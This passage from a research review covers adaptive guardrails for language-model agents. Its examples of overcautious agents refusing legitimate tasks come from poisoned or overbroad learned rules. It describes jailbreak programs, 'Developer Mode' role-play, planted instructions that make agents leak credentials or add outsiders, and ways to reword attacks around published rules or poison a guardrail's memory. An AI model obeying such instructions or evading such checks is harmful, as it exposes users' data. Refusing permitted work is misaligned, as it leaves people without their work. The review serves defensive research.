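Le and colleagues tested SED with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and two attack programs that rewrite a request after seeing how the defended model responds. One, AutoDAN-Turbo, builds a collection of reusable strategies, and the other, X-Teaming, works over several turns of conversation. For comparison, they ran the same programs against four guardrails that don't learn during the test. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

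| Model | Attack program | No defence | Best fixed guardrail | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED did much better than Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent. Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, barely reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate, which was still 97.9%. GuardAgent, which has a model check each action against a fixed safety specification, let through 87.8% of attacks. It used the same model that SED used as its judge, so a capable judge alone doesn't explain SED's result.

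SED's lead is much smaller on the other two models, which resist these attacks better on their own. Against X-Teaming on GLM-5.2, SED beat the best fixed guardrail by only 1.6 points. An operator with a well-trained model can expect a lead closer to these results than to the headline figures.

These are also chat requests. When Le and colleagues tested agents that use tools, the attacks did not adapt to the defence. SED did very well in those tests, cutting the success rate of planted instructions on one benchmark from 49% to 0.4%, but this is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who sees the first attempt fail and tries another.

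### Which parts of SED do the work

Le and colleagues also built SED up one part at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each row adds something to the row above.

| What the agent receives | AutoDAN-Turbo success | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Rules written from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules merged and arranged in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% |

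Most of the improvement came before SED wrote any rules. Showing the agent earlier successful attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success by more than half. The agent may have recognised the same tricks, or any vivid warning might have made it more suspicious. The ablation didn't include a fixed, general warning, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Le and colleagues argue that the length of the added text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because results improve when SED writes and merges rules, which condenses many attacks into less text.

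The tree does more than tidy the library. The agent receives only three rules, plus their parents, at a time. If the library held five versions of the same rule, they could fill all three places, and merging them makes room for other rules.

A few rules can cover many attacks when the attacks resemble each other. SED built one library of 12 rules from 17 HarmBench incidents. One rule guarded against requests to play an unrestricted character in "Developer Mode". SED retrieved it 303 times and recorded it as successful in 289 of those.

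### Freezing the library

If the benefit comes from continued learning, a library that stops learning should become less effective as the attack continues. Le and colleagues tested this with X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, stopping all updates after the first 100 requests in one run and letting SED continue in another. Over the whole stream, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with the library that kept learning.

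So most of the protection came from the first 100 requests. The cumulative rates understate the later benefit, though, because they include the period when both libraries were still learning. If the stream contained all 320 requests that the AutoDAN-Turbo test used, the rates correspond to 75, 43 and 30 successful attacks, and continued learning prevented 13 over the last 220 requests. That is a useful gain, but 13 cases from a single stream are not many.

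Continued learning also lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks from another benchmark, AgentHarm. The agent scored 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with a frozen library and 63.1% with one that SED kept updating. Some of those tasks involve a step toward a legitimate goal that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked such tasks as harmful, and SED wrote rules that then blocked similar ones.

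Several features of these tests limit what they can show about a real attacker:

- The attack programs had a fixed number of queries per request. A more patient attacker might do better, although on a stream of 100 requests AutoDAN-Turbo's successes against SED took 10.9 attempts on average, so few can have come near the end of a 50-attempt budget.
- Each library started empty. This counts against SED, because some of the successes came before it had any rules.
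- The programs attacked the agent and not the learning loop. They didn't try to plant false lessons, or to word a request so that SED would retrieve irrelevant rules.
- Le and colleagues report no test in which a library built under one attack program faced the other. They themselves expect SED to do worse on attacks that differ substantially from past failures, because no rule may cover them or SED may not retrieve the right one.

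Retrieving the right rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. In one remaining failure, an agent that managed customer records had a relevant rule in its instructions and still sent customer feedback to an outside address.

### New families and attackers who read the rules

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly rules do on unfamiliar attacks. The paper's system looks for planted instructions in the text an agent reads. When it misses an attack, a model proposes a new check, and the system keeps the check only if it catches several attacks without blocking too much harmless text.

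On a new set of attacks hidden in files and web pages, 77% to 80% succeeded against the original checks, depending on the agent. Four learned checks reduced this to about 39%, but they were prompted by missed attacks from the same set. Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they introduced nine attack families one after another and held back half of the 200 cases. Detection of the held-back cases rose from 16% to 30%. At least two of the new checks caught every held-back case in the families they were written for, but most families never got a working check.

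Rules can therefore be excellent within a family of attacks and nearly useless outside it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail in production use, similarly remarks that an attack in a new form matches none of the accumulated rules. The order of learning also mattered. When the system received the misses from all nine families at once, it could not write a single check that passed its own tests, because the attacks had too little in common.

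Liang and colleagues then gave an attacker the text of the four learned checks from the earlier test and five attempts per case. The attacker started from 113 attacks that the checks had blocked. In 50 of them, the checks matched something the attack needed, such as a particular destination, so rewording didn't help. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. This is good evidence for tying a rule to something the attacker can't give up, as the rule about working passwords and outsiders does.

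One more update blocked all 38 rewritten attacks. It also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%, which Liang and colleagues treat as a slight increase. At that rate, a guardrail that checks a million harmless items a day would raise 20,000 false alarms instead of 4,000. The experiment ended after one full exchange, before the attacker could respond to this update, so it doesn't show whether further rewrites would succeed.

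A frozen set of rules can do better if it was first developed against an attacker that adapts. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) had a guardrail and an attacker take turns improving for four rounds. The attacker could see every refusal. Training also included earlier versions of the attacker, because a patch against the newest version can reopen a hole that an earlier one had found. They then froze the rules and tested them on tool-using agents, with new tasks and a different model as the attacker. With five attempts per task, attacks that altered what the agent read succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail and 55.0% with the best alternative.

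They also found that explaining refusals can help attackers. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment, and a forged notice tries to redirect the money. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in two transaction records, the attacker forges another record. Explaining instead that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient lets the agent correct the payment without telling the attacker anything useful. Across their tests, attack success was 30.3% with a guardrail that explained nothing, 39.3% with explanations based on hand-written guidance, and 31.1% with FORK's learned explanations. With FORK's explanations, agents also completed 9.8 points more of their legitimate tasks under attack.

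But training against one adaptive attacker doesn't guarantee safety against another. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a newer attack program on chat models that two other groups had trained against evolving attackers, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against every model. Man and colleagues did change the attacking model between training and testing, which is reassuring, but five attempts is few for an attacker determined to get the money.

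### When people repair their own defences

These attackers were all programs in a researcher's test. The online game Tensor Trust recorded eight months of attacks between human players. Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model and wrote instructions telling the model to admit only someone with the right access code. Other players submitted text to trick the model into replying "access granted". A successful attacker took 5% or 10% of the balance. Players could see the full text of each attack on their account, the model's reply and whether the attack had worked.

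Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 logged attacks. About 416,000 were against other players, and the rest were tests by players on their own defences or in a practice area. The researchers grouped attacks into families by how much their wording overlapped. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions checked 130 pairs of attacks, each pair from the same family, and found that both attacks used the same technique in 98% of pairs.

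Many accounts were largely abandoned, and the owner returned within a week of only 27% of breaches. Of the owners who returned, 78% changed their defence within that week. Attacks from the same family succeeded against the players who made a change 52% of the time between the breach and the change, and 22% of the time afterwards. After breaches that led to no change, the rate was 55%.

A fall from 52% to 22% could have other causes. An attack might stop working for everybody, or skilled players might lose interest in it and leave it to beginners. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each player with everyone else who faced the same family during the same periods:

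effect = (player's rate after − player's rate before) − (others' rate after − others' rate before)

This comparison needs attacks in all four groups, which only 203 breaches had. In those cases, the attack success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the player who changed the defence than against other defenders (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2).

The 203 breaches involve more popular attacks, more experienced players and slower repairs than the rest (a median delay of 16.8 hours, compared with 2.9). Five families account for 45% of the weight, although leaving out any one of them changes the estimate by at most 5 points. Players also chose when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to return, so an attacker who gave up on an account after seeing a new defence would not appear in the later figures. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction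 is fairly secure.

The more closely a later attack resembled the original, the more the repair helped. Attack success fell by 47.4 points for identical text, 37.8 for very close copies, 24.5 under the main definition of a family and 16.5 under a looser one. The people writing the repairs had just lost money and could read exactly how, but their repairs still worked best against the attack they had just seen. AIR's rule about forks had the same problem when it missed the spoon. Even the loosest definition doesn't count attackers who switched to a different technique.

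The players defended with instructions to the model, whereas agent guardrails check an agent's actions separately. The models also date from 2023 and were much easier to trick than current ones. The result supports the idea that defenders can learn from a logged attack, but the exact figures should not be applied to a modern coding agent.

### When the log teaches attackers

The log that helped players repair their defences also gave them working attacks. Players took 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and used them against someone else within a week.

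That number means little without a comparison, because active players both receive and make more attacks, and a popular attack eventually reaches everyone. For each attack a player received, Chen and colleagues drew up to five others that had gone to different players in the previous 24 hours. Those players' accounts used the same model and had similar balances. The player in question had not used any of these matched attacks before and did not receive them in the following two weeks. Players used 0.03% of the matched attacks.

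Most of the matched attacks had probably failed, so the gap partly reflects their quality. A tighter comparison uses the same text, which beat some players and failed against others. Players were 9.8 points more likely to reuse it if it had beaten them, so seeing the attack work did matter. Vaid's agents were less selective, since many copied a teammate's cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

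Of the reuse that occurred within two weeks, 81% happened on the first day. Almost all reuse came from players who were already attacking. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, losing to an attack raised the chance of reuse by only 0.4 percentage points compared with fending it off. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Texts that the attacker had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones.

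This suggests that the main danger in sharing an incident log is helping existing attackers, rather than turning honest employees into attackers. A public log would reach those attackers. Chen and colleagues propose that such a log could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without printing the attack, or withhold the text until the owner has repaired the defence. They also suggest letting owners test a received attack against a revised defence without being able to copy it.

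Nobody has tested these proposals, and attackers can also learn from a description. Players who received a near miss, where the model said "access granted" and then kept talking, rarely reused that exact text, but they tried other attacks from the same family about as often as players who had lost to such an attack. Withholding the text also makes defenders' work harder, because a regression set needs the actual attack and it is hard to write a precise rule from a summary. It is probably sensible to give the full trajectory to the people and systems that maintain the rules, and to other companies that have agreed to protect it, and to publish only the summary.

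Publishing the finished rule may be no safer than publishing the attack. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with only the rules and five tries got a third of the blocked attacks through.

### Whether a higher cost per attack counts as success

None of these systems stopped every attack, so part of their value is in making attacks take more effort. On a stream of 100 requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 with no defence, with a median of 3 attempts. Against SED, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 attempts.

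The rise from 3 to 11.5 greatly understates the added cost, because it leaves out the attacks that failed. Suppose the program makes 50 attempts before it gives up on a request, which was its budget in the main test. With no defence, it then needs about 5 attempts for each success:

(98 × 4.1 + 2 × 50) / 98 ≈ 5

Against SED it needs about 460:

(10 × 10.9 + 90 × 50) / 10 ≈ 460

Here 4.1 and 10.9 are the mean numbers of attempts in the attacks that worked. The cost per success rises about 90-fold, not fourfold.

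At an assumed two cents per attempt, though, 460 attempts cost about $9. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer gives up when an attack costs more than it earns. By that standard, the library protects something worth $5 but not a company's credentials. Nasr and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which a defence does not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day. Good encryption meets that standard because breaking it takes more computation than anybody has. The standard is right for leaks that nobody can undo, but applied generally it would rule out every guardrail described here, including ones that prevent most of the damage from attackers who don't try very hard.

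The number of attempts an attack takes matters more when the operator can see them. If 460 requests come from one account and nearly all of them fail, the pattern is suspicious even if each request looks ordinary. SED doesn't use this evidence because it discards refused attacks. The operator doesn't see the attempts of attackers who practise on their own copy of the product, and a person who plants instructions on a popular web page gets an attempt at every agent that reads it, with no extra effort.

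Attackers can also reuse an attack once it has been found, which lowers its cost per victim. In Tensor Trust, texts that a player had already received from someone else succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the player was the first to try. If an attack costs $9 to find and then works against 1,000 companies before they update their rules, it costs less than a cent per victim.

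## How attackers corrupt the log that rules are learned from

The attackers described so far tried to get past a guardrail's rules. When a guardrail learns its rules from its log, attackers can also change those rules, because the log records some of what they do.

An attacker may corrupt the log to make the guardrail let harmful actions through, which researchers call an integrity violation. Someone who wants the credentials file, for example, might repeatedly ask an agent to copy dummy passwords to a folder called `backup` and complain about each block. If the operator makes an exception for that folder, the attacker then has the agent copy the real file there. An attacker may instead try to make the guardrail block so much legitimate work that the operator turns it off. Researchers call it an availability violation when a guardrail blocks legitimate work. If staged incidents lead the operator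 to add a rule that blocks backups, the operator may disable the guardrail after a week of failed backups. The attacker can then copy the credentials by any method.

### How 101 emails ruined a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the availability of SpamBayes, a statistical filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the text of an email but not its headers, and the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam, which is the correct label.

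SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If *s* is the share of spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail that contains it, the basic score is

score = s / (s + h)

Suppose the organisation trains on 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "quarterly" occurs in 2 of the spams and 20 of the legitimate emails. Its score is 0.09, which makes it a sign of legitimate email. If 101 more spams arrive and all contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. If those spams also contain a more common word, one that occurs in 50 of the original spams and 500 of the legitimate emails, that word's score rises from 0.09 to only 0.23.

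The attacker doesn't need to know which words matter, because one email can hold a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues filled each attack email with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When 101 of these emails made up 1% of the training mail, the spam filter SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each email was so long. At 2% of the training mail, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

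Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which is harder to notice. For example, a company could train a customer's spam filter to hide a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the rival's name, products and staff. With 300 such messages in an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target email changed how SpamBayes classified it in 60% of cases. The test covered only 20 target emails.

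One defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the two on 50 other emails, and discards the message if it lowers accuracy too much. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spams. But the defence missed the focused attack, which targets a particular future email, because that email had not arrived yet and so wasn't among the test emails. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes focused attacks as a persistent challenge.

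*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that, for a spam filter, this defence has to train extra classifiers for every message it examines and needs a sizeable set of clean test messages. Checking written rules takes much less work, because there are few of them and the operator only has to run the stored legitimate cases with and without each new one. But the check would have the same weakness, since a rule that blocks backups will pass if no stored case uses the backup command.

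### Misleading a rule writer with genuine attacks

In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that wrote blocking rules for network worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. One version of a system called Polygraph collected copies of a worm, found the byte strings they all shared, and blocked any traffic containing all of those strings. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a worm's author could defeat this even if Polygraph learned only from genuine copies of the worm.

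The attacker puts 400 meaningless strings in every copy of the worm. Polygraph then learns a rule that requires all 400, so a copy that leaves one out gets through. Once Polygraph captures such a copy and corrects the rule, the attacker leaves out another string, and can repeat this until none are left.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm that could infect a million computers while Polygraph monitored 1,000 internet addresses. Between one captured copy and the next, the worm infected about a thousandth of the computers it had not yet reached. The share infected after *s* captured copies is therefore

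1 − 0.999ˢ

If Polygraph normally needs five copies of a worm to write a correct rule, the worm has infected 0.5% of the computers by the time it has them. With the 400 extra strings, Polygraph needs 400 copies, and the worm infects 33% of the computers before then. These figures assume that every corrected rule reaches every computer instantly, which favors Polygraph.

An attacker could do the same to an agent's guardrail by using one odd file name in every staged leak, so that the learned rule includes that name. A language model that writes rules has an advantage over Polygraph here, because it can analyze why an action was harmful. The harm comes from passwords reaching outsiders, whatever the file is called. Newsome and colleagues recommended this kind of analysis for worms too.

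Chung and Mok (2006) demonstrated in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that attackers could also make these systems block normal traffic. In one version, the attacker's computer first behaves suspiciously enough for the system to start learning from its traffic, then sends requests that resemble ordinary ones. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new rule on a stored collection of normal traffic fails to prevent this when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they described two attacks that such testing can't stop. A guardrail's regression set is probably vulnerable in a similar way, because it can't contain every kind of legitimate work.

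Deliberate errors also do more damage than random ones. Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when 80% of its supposed worm samples were not worms. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues made its rules useless with 50% false samples, which they designed to resemble the real ones. Kim and colleagues chose LiSA's false reports at random, so its good results with 20% false reports may not hold up against an attacker.

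### Faking a change in the data

Attackers can also exploit an operator's monitoring for concept drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that standard drift detectors measure how much new data differ from old data, but not why they differ. An attacker can plant data that trigger a needless update, or data that contradict a real change and slow the system's response to it. Even if experts recognise the planted cases, reviewing them takes time needed for real ones.

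Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams, giving random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. Classifiers that relied on these detectors still did acceptably with 10% wrong labels, but above that they got much worse, in many cases approaching random guessing. A detector designed to discount suspicious examples still worked well at 25%. Coherent batches of false data did more damage than scattered wrong labels.

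An outsider would struggle to produce 10% of a company's agent log, but needs far fewer entries to waste a reviewer's time. If one person checks unusual actions, fifty strange but harmless ones could delay the discovery of a real leak until the next day.

### Poisoning a guardrail's memory

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both aims on a guardrail that learns from experience. Each entry in Membrane's memory describes a type of attack, the conditions that justify a block, and similar harmless requests that the guardrail should allow. A guard model reads the relevant entries before it decides whether to block a request.

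Membrane was tested against two attackers. The weaker one supplies false feedback, such as marking harmless requests as harmful, and Membrane writes its own memory entries from that feedback. The stronger one knows the format of the entries and writes false ones directly into the memory. The table gives the results in percent for different shares of poisoned data.

| Attacker's method | Aim | Measure | No poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
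|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback | Let harm through | Attack success | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| False feedback | Block legitimate requests | Harmless requests refused | 10.8 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Direct writing | Let harm through | Attack success | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Direct writing | Block legitimate requests | Harmless requests refused | 10.8 | 22.1 | 32.1 |

Poisoning barely affected attack success, even when the attacker could write whatever they liked. The rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is one extra success in 250 attempts. But refusals of harmless requests tripled under the stronger attacker. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard model uses entries as background information and can override them. It is presumably more likely to override a logged instruction to allow an obviously harmful request than one to be careful.

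This is encouraging about integrity but not conclusive. The requests were chat prompts from HarmBench, not actions by an agent with tools. Choi and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows the guard model's instructions and writes false examples of what to allow. Other researchers have had more success attacking agents that learn new skills from experience, by getting them to learn ones that later do what the attacker wants.

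### How one real attack can teach too much

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested whether one successful attack could lead SED to refuse legitimate work. SED writes rules from its own agent's harmful trajectories and puts them in the agent's instructions. Noor and Jiang ran it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, one of which imitates Slack. Their experiment worked like this:

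1. The agent reads text with a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and obeys it.
2. SED's judge correctly labels the trajectory harmful.
3. SED writes a rule. The right lesson is to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted text, but the rule may treat membership changes themselves as unsafe.
4. Noor and Jiang freeze the rules, then give the agent five legitimate tasks that involve adding or inviting people and four unrelated tasks.

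They did this ten times with a Nemotron model as the agent, and also did ten comparison runs in which SED had learned from an ordinary attack that didn't involve channel membership. The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks in the comparison runs but only 18 of 50 after the poisoned episode, and it refused at least one in every poisoned run. It still completed all the unrelated tasks. The hidden instruction failed in all 60 further attempts, so an operator who tracked only attack success would have seen no problem.

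A second set of ten poisoned runs gave 26 of 50, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all ten runs again did worse than the comparison. More poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. When SED then processed harmless work, the success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in the library and still affected requests to add several people at once.

The poison in this experiment was an ordinary attack on a common task, so an attacker who only wanted access to the channel could have caused the same damage by accident. In the credentials case, a malicious web page might get an agent to copy passwords to a public folder once. If SED then learns a rule against copying files to public folders, that rule also stops the marketing team from publishing its logo.

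SED can also learn such rules without an attacker. Its judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

The attack works only if the agent obeys planted instructions. Nemotron did so in 7 of 8 tests in the Slack setting, as did OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the poisoning worked on both. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted, so SED had no harmful trajectory to learn from. Operators whose agents most need extra protection are therefore the most at risk.

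Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED's judge, its rules and the way it organises and retrieves them, and all five failed. For example, they put forged audit logs and receipts in the text the agent read, to make the judge report harm that hadn't occurred. It did so in none of ten cases, because it relied on what the agent had done. The judge also detected the harm in all three cases where they split it across several innocent-looking steps. These tests are small, however. Zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%, and three cases provide very little evidence.

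### Counterexamples and tests for broad rules

The main danger is a rule that is too broad, so one defence is to show the rule writer a legitimate case alongside the attack. For the credentials rule, the legitimate case might be someone copying a logo to the public folder. Noor and Jiang took this idea from Membrane and gave SED one matching legitimate example when it wrote its rule.

They also built an automatic test that runs before SED saves a rule. A model invents eight legitimate requests similar to the blocked action. The rule is too broad if it would reject them, or if it restricts an action, such as adding someone, regardless of who asked for it. If the rule is too broad, SED gets up to two chances to narrow it, and the rule must still detect the original attack. The table gives the share of legitimate membership tasks that the agents completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it covers only the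 tasks that the model could reliably do without the poison.

| Defence | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| One legitimate counterexample | 82% | 72% |
| Automatic test for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Neither method is clearly better, since their ranking differs between the two models and the difference on Nemotron could be chance. Planted instructions still failed in every test. The automatic test did better when someone asked to add several people at once, succeeding in 8 of 10 Nemotron runs, against 3 of 10 for the single counterexample. In those ten runs, SED proposed 25 rules, of which 15 were acceptable, 9 became acceptable after narrowing, and 1 stayed too broad. But the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule explicitly allowed it, which better rules can't fix.

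The automatic test needs only a few extra model calls per rule and doesn't slow the agent's normal work. Counterexamples require someone to find a suitable legitimate case, and they can let some attacks through. In tests with agent tasks, when Choi and colleagues removed the paired conditions from Membrane's entries, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, but attack success fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. An operator protecting production passwords might prefer the stricter version.

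Attackers can also corrupt the counterexamples. If an attacker supplies a case that gets labeled legitimate, the learned rule can include an exception that lets the credentials out. The operator should therefore take counterexamples from work that a trusted person has checked.

### Human confirmation

A person could approve each rule before it takes effect, which is more practical than approving every action because there are far fewer rules. In Noor and Jiang's ten runs, the reviewer would have had 25 rules to read. In a discussion of Nelson and colleagues' defence on the SpamBayes mailing list, one user replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand (Van Gasse, 2008, *interesting paper*).

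A poisoned rule can look sensible. After an outsider joins a private channel, for example, a rule against adding people to private channels seems like a natural response. The reviewer needs to see both the incident that prompted the rule and the recent legitimate actions it would have blocked.

The attack can also succeed again before the rule is confirmed. For leaked credentials, it is probably better to apply the rule immediately and have it expire after a day or two unless someone confirms it. That limits how long a bad rule can block work, although an attacker could still cause a short disruption.

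### Weighting entries by source

Membrane can also give less weight to entries that nobody has vetted. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, poisoned entries that an attacker wrote directly into the memory never reached the guard model, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.1% back to 10.8%.

This protection would also shut out honest new lessons until somebody vetted them. Membrane ranks entries by their similarity to the request multiplied by their weight. A perfect match has a similarity of 1, and two unrelated texts score about 0.5. An unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 therefore scores only 0.1 even if it matches perfectly, while a vetted entry with a weight of 1 scores about 0.5 even if it is about something else. At this weight, the defence in effect relies on human confirmation. A weight of 0.7 or 0.8 would let close matches through, but presumably some poison too.

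Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, use a more precise method for agents' general memory. Their system records what kind of claim each memory makes and the strongest kind its source is entitled to make. The kinds run from descriptions, which commit nobody to anything, through facts, preferences and rules, to permissions. A memory counts only as the weaker of the two:

effective level = min(kind of claim, authority of source)

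Suppose a web page states that the security team has approved sharing credentials with contractors. A web page has no authority to grant permission, so the agent can report the claim but can't treat it as approval.

In tests with GPT-5.6-terra, 26.7% of attacks on an undefended memory worked. A stricter source-based defence cut this to 2.7%, but the agent then recalled only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember. With SAFE-Mem, 2.6% of attacks worked and the agent recalled 86.3%. So restricting how an agent may use a memory can stop about as many attacks as discarding memories from untrusted sources, while letting the agent recall far more of what users asked it to remember.

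This would be harder to apply to rules learned from incidents. In SAFE-Mem, a claim drawn from several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one. An incident caused by a malicious web page includes the text of that page, so a rule written from it would count only as a description until a person endorsed it. That would have stopped Noor and Jiang's poisoned rule, but it would also delay every good rule that SED learns from planted instructions.

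### Limits on one source

An operator can also limit how much any one source contributes to a rule. VEPA normally requires 13 supporting cases before a rule takes effect, but one attacker could stage all 13. If the operator counts each account only once, the attacker needs 13 accounts. The limit has to apply to whatever gives the attacker influence. Limiting the number of messages would do little against the dictionary attack, because each message contained 90,000 words. If SpamBayes had counted at most 500 words per message, the attacker would have needed about 180 times as many messages.

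The drawback is that genuine incidents can also come from one source, for example when one team tries a new tool before everyone else. Operators also can't wait for a second team to leak credentials before adding a rule against it. Noor and Jiang's attack needed only one episode, so limits of this kind would stop it only if the operator were willing to ignore single incidents, including serious ones.

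### Rollback

If a bad rule enters the library anyway, the operator can delete it without retraining anything. It helps to store the incidents behind each rule, as SHE does, and to keep earlier versions of any rules the system merges. Otherwise, a bad rule may survive as part of a more general one. Restoring last week's library is simpler but discards everything useful the system has learned since.

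Rollback works only after somebody notices the problem, and in Noor and Jiang's test the only sign was that the agent refused certain requests. An operator would have to track refusals by type of task, because the agent could refuse every request of one type without noticeably changing the overall refusal rate.

Deleting the poisoned rule because of complaints may also help the attacker, since the original attack could work again. When Noor and Jiang ran the agent without any learned rules, the hidden instruction worked in all six tests. It is safer to narrow the rule and add both the attack and the wrongly refused requests to the regression set.

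## How fast a guardrail can be updated and tested

An attack that works today keeps working until the operator changes the guardrail. A rough estimate of what the delay costs is

expected harm = attempts per hour × success rate × hours until the fix

Suppose attackers try 50 times an hour to get a company's agents to publish credentials, and 20% of the attempts succeed. At 10 leaks an hour, the company suffers 160 leaks if the fix takes 16 hours and 900 if it takes 90.

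The hours of exposure start at the first successful attack, so they include the time the company takes to notice it. If that takes a week, shortening the repair from 90 hours to 16 prevents only 29% of the leaks. Attempts also come unevenly. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, saw a huge spike in attempts on a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software soon after the flaw became public, as Graham-Cumming (2019) reports in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. In a case like this, an hour saved just after publication blocks more attempts than an hour saved later.

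### One example and a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some attacks will always get through. The group, which included researchers at Anthropic, proposed watching for new jailbreaks, collecting a few examples, having a model write many variants of each, and updating the filter with them.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a harmful request in an unfinished Python script, writing it in cipher, or leading up to it over several turns. The defence used as few as one successful example of each. A Llama model summarised the strategy behind the example, then tried to write 1,000 variants per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Of the five ways they compared of using the results, fine-tuning a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts worked best.

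Fine-tuning a guard on one example per attack strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar variants and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over three chat models. The unfamiliar variants were new versions of strategies in the examples, such as Morse code in place of a simple letter-shifting cipher, not new strategies. Search patterns written by a language model cut the success rate more than 15-fold on familiar variants, but their performance dropped much more than the fine-tuned guard's on unfamiliar ones.

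The fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks across both kinds of test when trained without the generated variants, and about 1.3% when trained with the full set. Some variants were poor. One was meant to ask how to build a bomb but instead asked how to build a device to warn a community of an emergency, and training on it would teach the guard to block a harmless request. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same public collection, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

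Peng and colleagues counted how many examples a defence needs but did not measure how many hours it needs. They also assumed somebody can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and did not test attackers who know how the defence updates itself. They doubt that rapid response is enough where a single failure does great harm. It works better against an attacker who needs many successful exchanges than against one who needs to get the credentials file only once.

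*AdaptiveGuard* automates the decision to update a guardrail. It uses a classifier built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compares the classifier's internal representation of each prompt with the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts. If a prompt is further from both averages than nearly all the training prompts are, the system treats it as unusual and updates the classifier.

In tests with ten kinds of jailbreak, this detector flagged about 95% of the attacks. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about 3% of ordinary prompts. The classifier then needed a median of two attack prompts to reach its best detection rate, though one kind of attack required 38. Two prompts were enough for attacks built on a fixed template, since those prompts share most of their wording. Attacks encoded in Base64 or written in Zulu required more.

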